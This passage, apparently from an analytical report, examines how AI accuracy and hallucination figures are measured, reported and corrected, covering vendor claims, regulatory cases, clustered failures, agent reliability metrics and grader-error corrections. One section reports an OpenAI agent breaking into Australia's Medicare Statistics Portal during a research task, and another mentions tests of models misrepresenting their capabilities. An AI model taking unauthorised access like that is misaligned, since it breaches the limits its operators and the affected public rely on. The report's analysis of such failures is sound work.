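A relative claim is even harder to interpret when the company leaves out the error rates it compares. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a new default model for ChatGPT in May 2026 and reported that it produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. The announcement does not give either model's error rate or the size of either test.

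A 52.5% reduction could mean any of these changes:

| Wrong claims before | Wrong claims after | Errors avoided per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.5% | 105 |
| 2% | 0.95% | 10.5 |
| 0.2% | 0.095% | about 1 |

A model that is wrong 9.5% of the time is still dangerous for someone asking about a drug dose, while one that is wrong 0.095% of the time may be safer than many alternatives.

The decimal place in a figure like 52.5% suggests a precision that the test may not have had. Wrong claims fall by exactly 52.5% whether they drop from 40 to 19 or from 4,000 to 1,900. If the models made equal numbers of claims and the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from 18% to 72% in the small test and from 50% to 55% in the large one.

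"Fewer hallucinated claims" could also refer to the number of wrong claims or to their share of all claims. The difference matters here because OpenAI also made the new model's answers shorter. If they contained 30% fewer claims, a 52.5% fall in the number of wrong claims would lower their share by only 32%. Answers would still contain 52.5% fewer errors, but part of that drop would come from the model saying less.

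When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported the improvement in accuracy both per claim and per response. On prompts where users had flagged errors, the new model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. Both percentages can be right, because removing a third of the errors from a response that contains several often leaves at least one. If errors were independent and responses had stayed the same length, the two percentages would imply that about 79% of GPT-5.2's responses to these prompts contained an error, and about 65% of GPT-5.4's.

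Longer answers could also explain the difference. In OpenAI's tests on health conversations, GPT-5.4's responses averaged 3,311 characters and GPT-5.2's 2,676. If the number of claims rose in proportion to length, the new model would make 24% more claims per response. With each claim 33% less likely to be false, the number of wrong claims per response would fall by 17%. A company that advertised only the 33% would be accurate about individual claims, but a user who needs a whole answer to be correct would gain about half as much.

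Even when a vendor publishes both error rates, the figures may not be stable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) describes the changes to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It changed them to 2% and 9.4% later that day, and had restored the original figures by the following evening. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run.

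Noise of a few percentage points is large next to a rate of 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that OpenAI's system card did not include the number of test items. With 300 items, a result of 4.2% would have a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 7%, so 2% and 4.2% could easily come from the same model. With 3,000 items, the interval would be about 3.5% to 5%, and chance would be unlikely to explain the change.

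The 4.2% may not measure factual errors in general either. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the benchmark with its tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The page also reports that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%. The benchmark therefore probably counts cases such as a model claiming to have a tool it lacks, rather than errors such as getting a historical date wrong.

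The page also carries a disclaimer that each score is the highest achieved at any level of reasoning effort, so users who choose a faster setting may get worse results. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are not unusual, but companies should explain what changed in the test when they revise a score.

### Claims that customers and regulators challenged

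In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies over its accuracy claims. The Dallas company's software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Paxton's office concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no fine.

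A hospital would have struggled to check the claim on its own. If the true rate were one severe error per 10,000 summaries, ten times the advertised limit, staff who reviewed 10,000 summaries would have a 37% chance of finding no severe errors. The rate also depends on the unit counted. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 5,000 summaries. Under the settlement, Pieces must define any such measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the figure, unless an independent auditor has substantiated the claim.

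Turnitin, which sells software for detecting plagiarism, added a detector for AI-written text in April 2023. The company said the detector wrongly flagged less than 1% of human-written documents, a measure called the false positive rate. Vanderbilt University turned the detector off that August. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and calculated that a detector with a 1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

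Vanderbilt's arithmetic gives a sound upper estimate. It assumes that people wrote all 75,000 papers, which is reasonable for 2022 because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November. The resulting count is more useful to a university than the percentage, because each false positive may lead to an accusation against a student.

By mid-2023 Turnitin had qualified its claim of a false positive rate below 1%, saying that it applied to documents in which the detector attributed at least 20% of the text to AI. For single sentences, the false positive rate was about 4%. At that rate, a human-written essay of 100 sentences would have four flagged sentences on average, but would usually stay below the 20% threshold. A teacher who treats one highlighted sentence as proof is relying on the sentence-level result, which has the higher false positive rate.

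The chance that a flagged paper is honest work depends on how many papers were written with AI, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose the detector catches 85% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If students used AI for 10% of 75,000 papers, the detector would flag 6,375 AI-written papers and 675 honest ones, so about 10% of the flagged papers would be honest work. If students used AI for only 2% of the papers, that share would be about 37%, with the same error rates.

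In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission challenged the accuracy claims made for another AI detector. Workado had advertised its product as 98% accurate, but the commission alleged that independent tests found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, little better than chance. The commission also alleged that Workado told customers it had developed the detector on a wide range of material, when it had trained or adjusted the underlying model only for academic writing. A high score on academic text would be weak evidence of accuracy on blog posts or marketing copy. The commission's final order, issued that August, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence.

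### What European law requires

American regulators mostly act against accuracy claims after a company has made them. The European Union's AI Act instead requires disclosure in advance. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, to report performance for specific groups of people. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

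The EU AI Act lets providers choose the accuracy metric. A company could declare an error rate per claim or per response, and the law sets no general formula for choosing the test sample. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods that would make such figures easier to compare. A general chatbot or a search summary usually falls outside the high-risk category, so its provider does not have to declare an accuracy rate to users.

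Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online services that use automated tools to moderate content must publish indicators of the tools' accuracy and their possible rate of error. The largest platforms must also break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. Google must therefore report the accuracy of software that moderates content in Search, but this requirement does not cover the factual accuracy of AI Overviews.

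## How failures gather on particular queries and users

An accuracy rate, even one from a well-chosen sample, doesn't show how failures are distributed across queries. A system that fails 1% of the time on every query has the same error rate as one that always fails on 1% of its traffic and never on the rest.

A user who gets a bad response from the first system can ask again and will get a good one 99% of the time. On the second system, asking again brings another failure. Even on the first system, retrying helps only people who realise that the response was bad.

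The two systems also distribute failures differently across users. Suppose a million people each have their own query and send it once a day for 100 days. On the first system, about 63% of them see at least one failure, and only about one in 2,000 sees more than five. On the second, 10,000 people see a failure every day and the other 990,000 never see one.

If a query suddenly becomes popular and a million people send it, the first system gives about 10,000 of them a bad response. If the second system always fails on that query, all one million get a bad response, probably with the same mistake. But concentrated failures are easier to fix, because a company that finds the bad query can block it.

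A query can fail consistently when the web has little good material on its subject. Google blamed such a "data void" for the AI Overview's answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly any serious pages discuss eating rocks, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website, and the AI Overview linked to that page. A second search would probably have found the same article. Google added that the odd results mostly came from rare queries, and that it had looked for patterns behind them instead of fixing queries one by one.

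The Guardian found that Google's AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without mentioning that those ranges depend on age, sex and ethnicity. In January 2026, Google removed Overviews for the specific phrases the investigation had flagged, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). This kind of fix may not help people who word the question differently.

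Fixing a failure depends on someone finding the query that causes it. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it.

### Running the same task again

AI agents use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with several steps. Researchers measure their performance over repeated runs in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds on at least one of k runs of the same task. Pass^k, which comes from a set of simulated customer service tasks called τ-bench, is the chance that it succeeds on all k runs. Both measures are averages over many tasks.

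Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half, so its average success rate is 90%. Over eight runs, it succeeds every time on tasks in the first half, but the probability that it does so on a task in the second half is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Its pass^8, the expected share of tasks on which it succeeds in all eight runs, is therefore about 58%. Raising the 90% average to the eighth power gives only 43%, because that calculation ignores the difference between the two halves.

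The table compares this agent with two others that have the same average.

| Success rate by task | Same task, eight successes in eight runs | Same task, at least one success in two runs | Eight tasks picked at random, all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% | 99% | 43% |
| 100% on half, 80% on half | 58% | 98% | 43% |
| 100% on nine tenths, 0% on one tenth | 90% | 90% | 43% |

The average is enough for someone who brings a new task each time, as the last column shows, but a company that runs the same task every night needs to know which tasks fail and how often. Raising the average to the power of k never overstates pass^k, the average chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, and understates it whenever success rates differ between tasks.

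To estimate pass^k for one task, testers run it n times and calculate what fraction of the possible groups of k runs contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent with eight successes in ten runs. Its estimated pass^8 is 1 in 45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. Ten runs can only give a pass^8 estimate of 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so the estimate is nearly useless for a single task, though it is right on average over many tasks.

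Many published scores can't be used to estimate, even roughly, how failures are concentrated. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which uses ten runs on each of 500 tasks, notes that related work often reports only an average success rate, too often from a single run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends the more useful approach of separating tasks that an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none.

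*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, even with random word choice turned off where the models allowed it. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose much more than the paper's overall reliability score.

Their definition of consistency may explain part of that gap. For a task with success rate p, the consistency score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. If an agent's success rate on a task improves from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, while its pass^k would rise. One of the two benchmarks was also small, because Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that earlier researchers had found to be free of errors.

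*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, and its results depend on the kind of task. On tasks labelled "stop", OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the same share of tasks on all three attempts as it solved at least once. It therefore solved each task either every time or never, and retrying gained nothing. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once in three attempts, and *DMAIC-Bench* reports that failures on these tasks recur across attempts. The figure of 11 alone does not prove that retrying is useless, because it would also include an agent that solved every task on one of its three attempts.

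### Topic and wording

The share of claims in Overviews that the cited pages support varies by topic, though not always in the expected direction. Xu and colleagues compared claims with the cited pages, but they could not fairly check live information such as weather forecasts or school closings, because the pages had changed by the time they downloaded them. Without such queries, 18 of their 19 topics had between 86% and 95% of claims supported. Shopping was lowest in that range at 86% and health highest at 95%, so unsupported claims were nearly three times as common in shopping as in health.

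The health result is based on 74 Overviews for trending searches. A claim can also match its cited page and still be wrong or leave out something important. Agnoli and colleagues found many more problems in answers to longer health questions.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, sent Google 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025. Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet on 322 results pages, and the two were inconsistent on about a third of those pages. For questions that began with "when", 57% of the pairs gave mismatched numbers, such as different ages or durations. Direct contradictions appeared only on yes-or-no questions, in 11% of pairs.

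These rates measure disagreement, but they also limit how accurate the two features can be. Across all question types, 20.5% of pairs gave opposite answers or mismatched numbers. If at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, the error rates of Overviews and snippets on these pages add up to at least 20.5%. In Google's 2024 tests, the two features were about equally accurate. If that holds here, each is wrong at least 10% of the time. These minimums are lower if some of the questions about babies have no single exact answer.

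Hu and colleagues also found 157 Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% of these had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones, so Google was filtering out some of its worst answers.

Even within a single topic, failure rates can depend on how a prompt is worded. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) describes tests of Google's two AI search features, Overviews and AI Mode, on accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. For each feature, testers identified 214 prompts that called for a crisis hotline or medical referral. Overviews supplied one in 58% of cases and AI Mode in 77%. The rate for Overviews was 71% when the prompt was an explicit statement about suicide, but about 50% when the statement was indirect. People who find it hardest to say what is wrong may therefore be the least likely to get help.

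The testers wrote these prompts, so the percentages do not describe all children's searches. Common Sense Media also calculated that a system that caught 95% of crisis signals would still miss about 1,900 a year in the United States. That calculation applies a 5% failure rate to the roughly 38,000 suicides expected each year among Google users, as if each person had made exactly one relevant search. If only half had made one and the rest none, the number missed would be 950.

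### Rare subjects and less-used languages

A language model has usually seen less text about a rare subject, so it has less to draw on. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had three language models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, then checked the statements against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 74% to 88% of GPT-5's statements about the most popular subjects and 50% to 63% of its statements about the rarest.

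The average score on such a test depends heavily on the mix of subjects. Braslavski and colleagues divided the subjects by popularity into three groups that each drew a third of Wikipedia page views. The most popular group of rivers contained just 81, or 0.2% of those with an English page. The researchers aimed to draw 70% of the test from the least popular group and only 10% from the most popular. If a model got 80%, 70% and 55% of statements right on the three groups, from most to least popular, it would average about 61% on that mix, but 68% if the groups were weighted by page views.

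Newer models do not always make more errors on rare subjects. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), 76% of GPT-5.4's statements about the least-documented subjects were correct, almost the same as the 79% for the best-documented. The model mostly left more out, giving 24% of the known facts about the least-documented subjects and 39% about the best-documented. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on both measures, and its share of correct statements fell from 63% for the best-documented subjects to 51% for the least-documented.

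Testers may also be unable to check what a model writes about obscure subjects. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia of about a million articles written by GPT-5-mini. On subjects that two other models had also chosen to write about, 88.6% of its claims proved true, compared with 68.4% on randomly chosen subjects with a Wikipedia page. In the random sample, 1.2% of claims were false and 30.5% could not be verified, so the true error rate for that sample could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

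The same difficulty affects less-used languages. Braslavski and colleagues cite three 2024 studies that found models write more accurate biographies in languages with more training text. One also found that biographies of people from Western countries were more accurate, whichever language the model used. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, but automated checking is also less reliable in languages with fewer sources.

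A subject that is obscure in one language may be well known in another. For natural disasters, the correlation between page views on the English and Chinese Wikipedias was only 0.16, so English readership is a poor guide to which disasters Chinese speakers ask about. A worldwide average would reveal little about errors in a language with few queries. If 1% of queries are in a language with a 15% error rate, they add only 0.15 percentage points to the overall rate.

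### Why clustered failures shrink a sample

When failures come in clusters, a sample contains less information than its size suggests. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If a sample of n observations consists of equal clusters of m observations each, then:

**Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

**Effective sample size = n / design effect**

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike results within a cluster are. It is 0 if two results from the same cluster are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they always match.

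Suppose testers pick 100 tasks at random and run each one ten times, for 1,000 runs in total. For the agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, ρ is the variance of the success rates (0.01) divided by 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.11. The design effect is 2, so the 1,000 runs give as much information about the average as 500 independent ones. For the agent that always succeeds on nine tenths of tasks and never on the others, ρ is 1 and the runs give only as much information as 100 independent ones. The margin of error around its 90% average is about 5.9 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points if all 1,000 runs were treated as independent. For the same number of extra runs, adding tasks makes the average more precise than repeating existing tasks does, although pass^k still requires repeated runs.

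Claims in the same response also form clusters. If every Overview in Xu and colleagues' study had 13 claims, each with an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, about 22% of Overviews would be fully supported, and only one or two of the 7,491 would have most of their claims unsupported. In fact, 42% were fully supported, and 205 had fewer than half of their claims supported. Differences in length explain some of the gap, but most of it probably arises because unsupported claims tend to occur together in the same Overview. With a ρ of 0.2, the study's 98,020 claims would provide about as much information as 29,000 independent ones. That is still plenty for estimating an overall rate, but the same proportional reduction matters much more for a topic with only a few dozen Overviews.

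Test questions can cluster too. SimpleQA, for example, has near-duplicate questions about Colombian municipalities, and a model that lacks a good source on the subject may get dozens of them wrong for the same reason.

### Errors that models share

A user who checks a doubtful answer with a second model may get the same error again. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

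Some of that agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two good models will both give a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. Faulty keys would also affect accurate models most, because those models make fewer real errors. Even so, agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately. Data voids are another likely cause of shared errors, because AI search tools from different companies may all find the same satirical page.

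Models that share judgments can also reject the same people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Not all of these rejections are errors, since the employers were filling the same job and some applicants suited it poorly. But when one model underrates an applicant, applying to other employers helps less than it would if their models erred independently.

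### When one failure outweighs thousands

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by how late the company had disclosed it, as Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*.

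An accuracy test that graded only the finished research would miss the break-in and might count the task as a success. Even a test that recorded the break-in as a failure would give it the same weight as a wrong date. If an agent gives a wrong trivia answer once in 100 tasks and takes a serious unauthorised action once in a million, the unauthorised actions account for most of the expected harm if each is more than 10,000 times as bad as a wrong answer. People will disagree about whether they are that much worse, and a test of ordinary size will probably contain no such action.

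Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation of a task's rules by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight, then subtract the result from 1 to get a safety score. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an average can hide rare catastrophes. But the safety score is itself an average. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. The worst violations also count only four times as much as the mildest.

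*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids this by keeping its measures separate. It calls for test reports to include recurring failures and the frequency and severity of errors. It also calls for minimum acceptable results to be set before testing begins, so an agent that fails on unauthorised actions cannot make up for it with better answers elsewhere.

### Are averages good enough for comparing models?

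When two models take the same test, the one with the higher average is the better choice if it does at least as well as the other on every kind of query. It is also the better choice if the test has the same mix of queries as the intended use, all failures do about the same harm, and users rarely repeat a task.

The ranking of two models can reverse when the mix of queries changes. Suppose model A fails on 1% of common queries and 20% of rare ones, while model B fails on 2% and 8%. If rare queries make up 5% of traffic, A has the lower error rate, at 1.95% against 2.3%. If they make up 10%, B has the lower rate, at 2.6% against 2.9%. A buyer with error rates for each kind of query could work out which model suits its own traffic, but measuring the rare kinds reliably requires testing more of them than a random sample would include.

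Comparing models task by task also reveals changes that cancel out in the average. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* does this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks tasks by how much their number of successful runs changed, then checks whether the gains outweigh the losses. Even a clear overall gain can include losses that matter to particular users. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on ten of 100 tasks from 60% to 100%, lowers it on ten others from 100% to 80%, and leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises by two percentage points, but a company that runs one of the second ten tasks every night goes from no failures to about six a month.

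## Grading mistakes when failures are rare

Every measured error rate depends on a grader, the person or AI model that decides whether each response failed. A grader's true positive rate is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good responses it flags. When failures are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones, because nearly all the responses are good.

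Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 responses and 10 of them are failures. A grader with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 9 of the failures and about 100 of the good responses. Counting all 109 flags as failures gives a failure rate of 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.01%, and only about one flag in twelve is correct. Yet the grader is right about 99.9% of all responses. A grader that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of them, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a grader when failures are rare.

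*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violent crime, gives a general condition for trusting flags. If 1% of cases are real, the true positive rate must be at least 99 times the false positive rate for at least half the flags to be right. If one case in 10,000 is real, the true positive rate must be at least 9,999 times the false positive rate. The chatbot grader's true positive rate is 900 times its false positive rate.

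Pinterest uses AI graders to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its policies. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that false flags distort a low rate much more than missed violations do. If 0.1% of views are violations, a grader that misses 10% of them lowers the measured rate by a tenth, but one that wrongly flags 0.1% of the other views nearly doubles it. Pinterest therefore writes its grading prompts mainly to avoid false flags. It also treats a sudden rise in violations as suspect until experts have checked the flagged items that contribute most to it.

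### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Testers who know both of a grader's rates can work back to the true error rate. The flagged rate is the true positive rate times the share of responses that are failures, plus the false positive rate times the share that are good. Solving for the share of failures gives:

**True error rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)**

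Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the chatbot, it gives (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.01%, which is correct.

The correction works here only because the false positive rate is known exactly. The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one causes a large relative error in the result.

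| False positive rate used in the correction | Estimated failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 66 |
| 0.09% | 21 |
| 0.10% (the true value) | 10 |
| 0.11% | −1 |

To measure the false positive rate, people might check 10,000 good responses and find that the grader had flagged ten. The 95% interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected estimate could be anything from zero to nearly 70 failures. To measure the rate to within 0.005 percentage points, people would have to check about 1.5 million good responses, which is more work than grading all 100,000 responses themselves.

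Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if testers knew the false positive rate was exactly 0.1%, the number of false flags would usually be between 80 and 120, which would move the corrected estimate by about 22 failures in either direction.

The same grader works well when failures are common. If 9% of responses fail, it flags 8.2%, and the correction recovers the 9%. Using a false positive rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1% would change the result by only about 0.1 percentage points. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

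### Oumi's hand check

Oumi's study of AI Overviews had a much higher failure rate, so its graders could be less exact. Webb reports that on 25 accurate Overviews, the model that judged whether cited passages supported each claim had no false positives and a false negative rate of about 3%. Having no false positives in 25 cases is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 11%, because a grader with that rate would still make none about one time in twenty.

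Oumi found that 33% of claims were unsupported. If its grader caught 97% of unsupported claims, the true share is 34% if the grader never flagged a supported claim, and 26% if it wrongly flagged 11% of supported claims. Either way, many claims lacked support. But if the grader had flagged only 5% of claims, the same 11% false positive rate could have accounted for every flag.

The share of wrong answers, 9%, is more exposed to this problem. GPT-5 graded those answers, and Webb gives no error rates for it. If Oumi had checked GPT-5 on 25 correct answers and found no mistakes, the false positive rate could still have been high enough to account for all 137 recorded errors. The rate was probably far lower, because comparing a short answer with a reference answer is easy. Checking 300 correct answers without finding a mistake would have lowered the upper limit on the false positive rate to about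 1%.

### Checking flagged and unflagged responses

People can remove false flags by reading the flagged responses. For the chatbot, they would read 109 responses and find the 9 real failures. To estimate how many failures the grader missed, they also need a random sample of the unflagged responses. The two checks combine as follows:

**True error rate = flagged share × share of flags that are right + unflagged share × share of unflagged responses that failed**

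Missed failures are hard to count. The 99,891 unflagged responses contain one failure, and people who check 1,000 of them will almost certainly find none. Finding none is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or about 300 missed failures. The testers therefore know of at least 9 failures but can't rule out 300 more. They can narrow the range by checking more of the unflagged responses that look risky, if they correct for oversampling them.

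*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) describes an audit of an AI grader that had searched posts by AI agents for disclosures about the agents' owners. People checked 600 flagged posts and found that 12% of the high-confidence flags and 41% of the medium-confidence flags were wrong. They also checked 361 unflagged posts and found 6 missed disclosures (1.7%).

The 1.7% is the share of unflagged posts that contained a disclosure. The paper calls it a false negative rate and concludes that missed disclosures are rare, but a false negative rate is the share of real disclosures that the grader missed. Suppose the grader flags 500 of 10,000 posts and 88% of the flags are right. It has found 440 disclosures and missed about 162 (1.7% of the other 9,500 posts), which is about a quarter of the total.

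### Combining machine and human grades

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of machine grades with a small number of human ones. As Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) explain in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, testers use the human-graded sample to measure how far the machine's average is off, then subtract that error from the machine's average on the large set. Let f be 1 if the machine flags a response and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if people judge it a failure and 0 if they don't. With N responses graded only by machine and n graded by both:

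**Estimated error rate = (sum of f over the N responses) / N − (sum of (f − Y) over the n responses) / n**

**95% margin of error = 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)**

Suppose an AI grader flags 12% of 100,000 responses. People grade another 1,000 from the same traffic and find 95 failures. On those 1,000, the AI grader flags 85 of the failures and 40 good responses, or 125 in total. It therefore overstates the failure rate by 3 percentage points (12.5% instead of 9.5%). Subtracting those 3 points from 12% gives an estimate of 9% for all traffic. The margin of error is 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 points from the human grades alone.

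The method gives a narrower margin of error than human grades alone when f − Y varies less than Y. For uncommon failures, this roughly means that the machine grader must make fewer mistakes than there are failures. The grader in the first example made 101 mistakes when there were only 10 failures, so including its grades would make the margin of error about three times as wide as using human grades alone.

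*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the machine grades an adjustable weight, λ:

**Estimated error rate = human failure rate + λ × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the human-graded sample)**

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the machine's grades. With the best weight, the margin of error in the 9% example falls to 1.2 points, the same as if people had graded about 2,300 responses instead of 1,000. In the example with 10 failures in 100,000, the best weight helps only as much as having people grade 8% more responses.

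According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a poor grader makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as testers did not also use the human-graded sample to build the grader. If they rewrote the grading prompt until the grader agreed with people on those 1,000 responses, the grader's mistakes would look rarer than they are and the interval would be too narrow.

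Rare failures can also make the interval too narrow. If one response in 10,000 fails, a human-graded sample of 1,000 contains no failures nine times out of ten, so testers have no evidence about how many failures the machine misses. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which tests a related method, reports that on one dataset of rare events its intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

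### How well corrections work in practice

Researchers often publish an AI grader's raw scores without correcting for the grader's mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This grader overstates the error rate of any model that is wrong less than 25% of the time and understates it for any model wrong more often. A model with a 1% error rate would appear to be wrong 10.6% of the time. For most true error rates, the 95% intervals around the raw scores almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

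The correction can produce a very wide interval. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, and used a tenth of the human votes to correct the predictions. In some comparisons, the 90% intervals around the raw scores never contained the true win rate. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always did, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, out of a possible 100. Tuned prediction-powered intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as intended.

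Even those intervals were no better than intervals from human votes alone. Each correction used only 41 to 49 votes, and the usual formula for that many votes gives an interval of about 24 to 26 points. Lee and colleagues tried seven AI graders on other Chatbot Arena data and similarly found that, with any of them, people's time would have been better spent grading the test responses directly. Using an AI grader was worthwhile on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

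One practical advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that testers can measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them, even on a model that fails more or less often. But this assumes that the grader judges every model's responses equally well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where it doesn't. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the AI grader's raw scores put Qwen ahead by 13 points. Correcting both models' scores with the same grader error rates widened that lead to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

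The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. On Gemma's answers, the grader's true positive rate was only 9 percentage points above its false positive rate, compared with 38 points on Qwen's. The correction divides by this difference, so a small difference magnifies any mismatch. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate human grades for each model, put Gemma ahead by 15 points, which overstated its lead.

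No correction can help if the grader's verdicts don't depend on whether the system failed. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated quality check passed every conversation, but people found 23 defects. With no flags and a measured true positive rate of zero, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero divided by zero.

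The AI grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the quality check passed all 220 because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Testers therefore need to measure the errors of the whole process that produces a published rate, including what happens after the grader gives its opinion.

### Human disagreement and wrong answer keys

All these corrections treat human grades as the truth, but people disagree with each other. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed. That level of agreement is reasonable for judging which of two answers is better, but far too low for measuring a small error rate.

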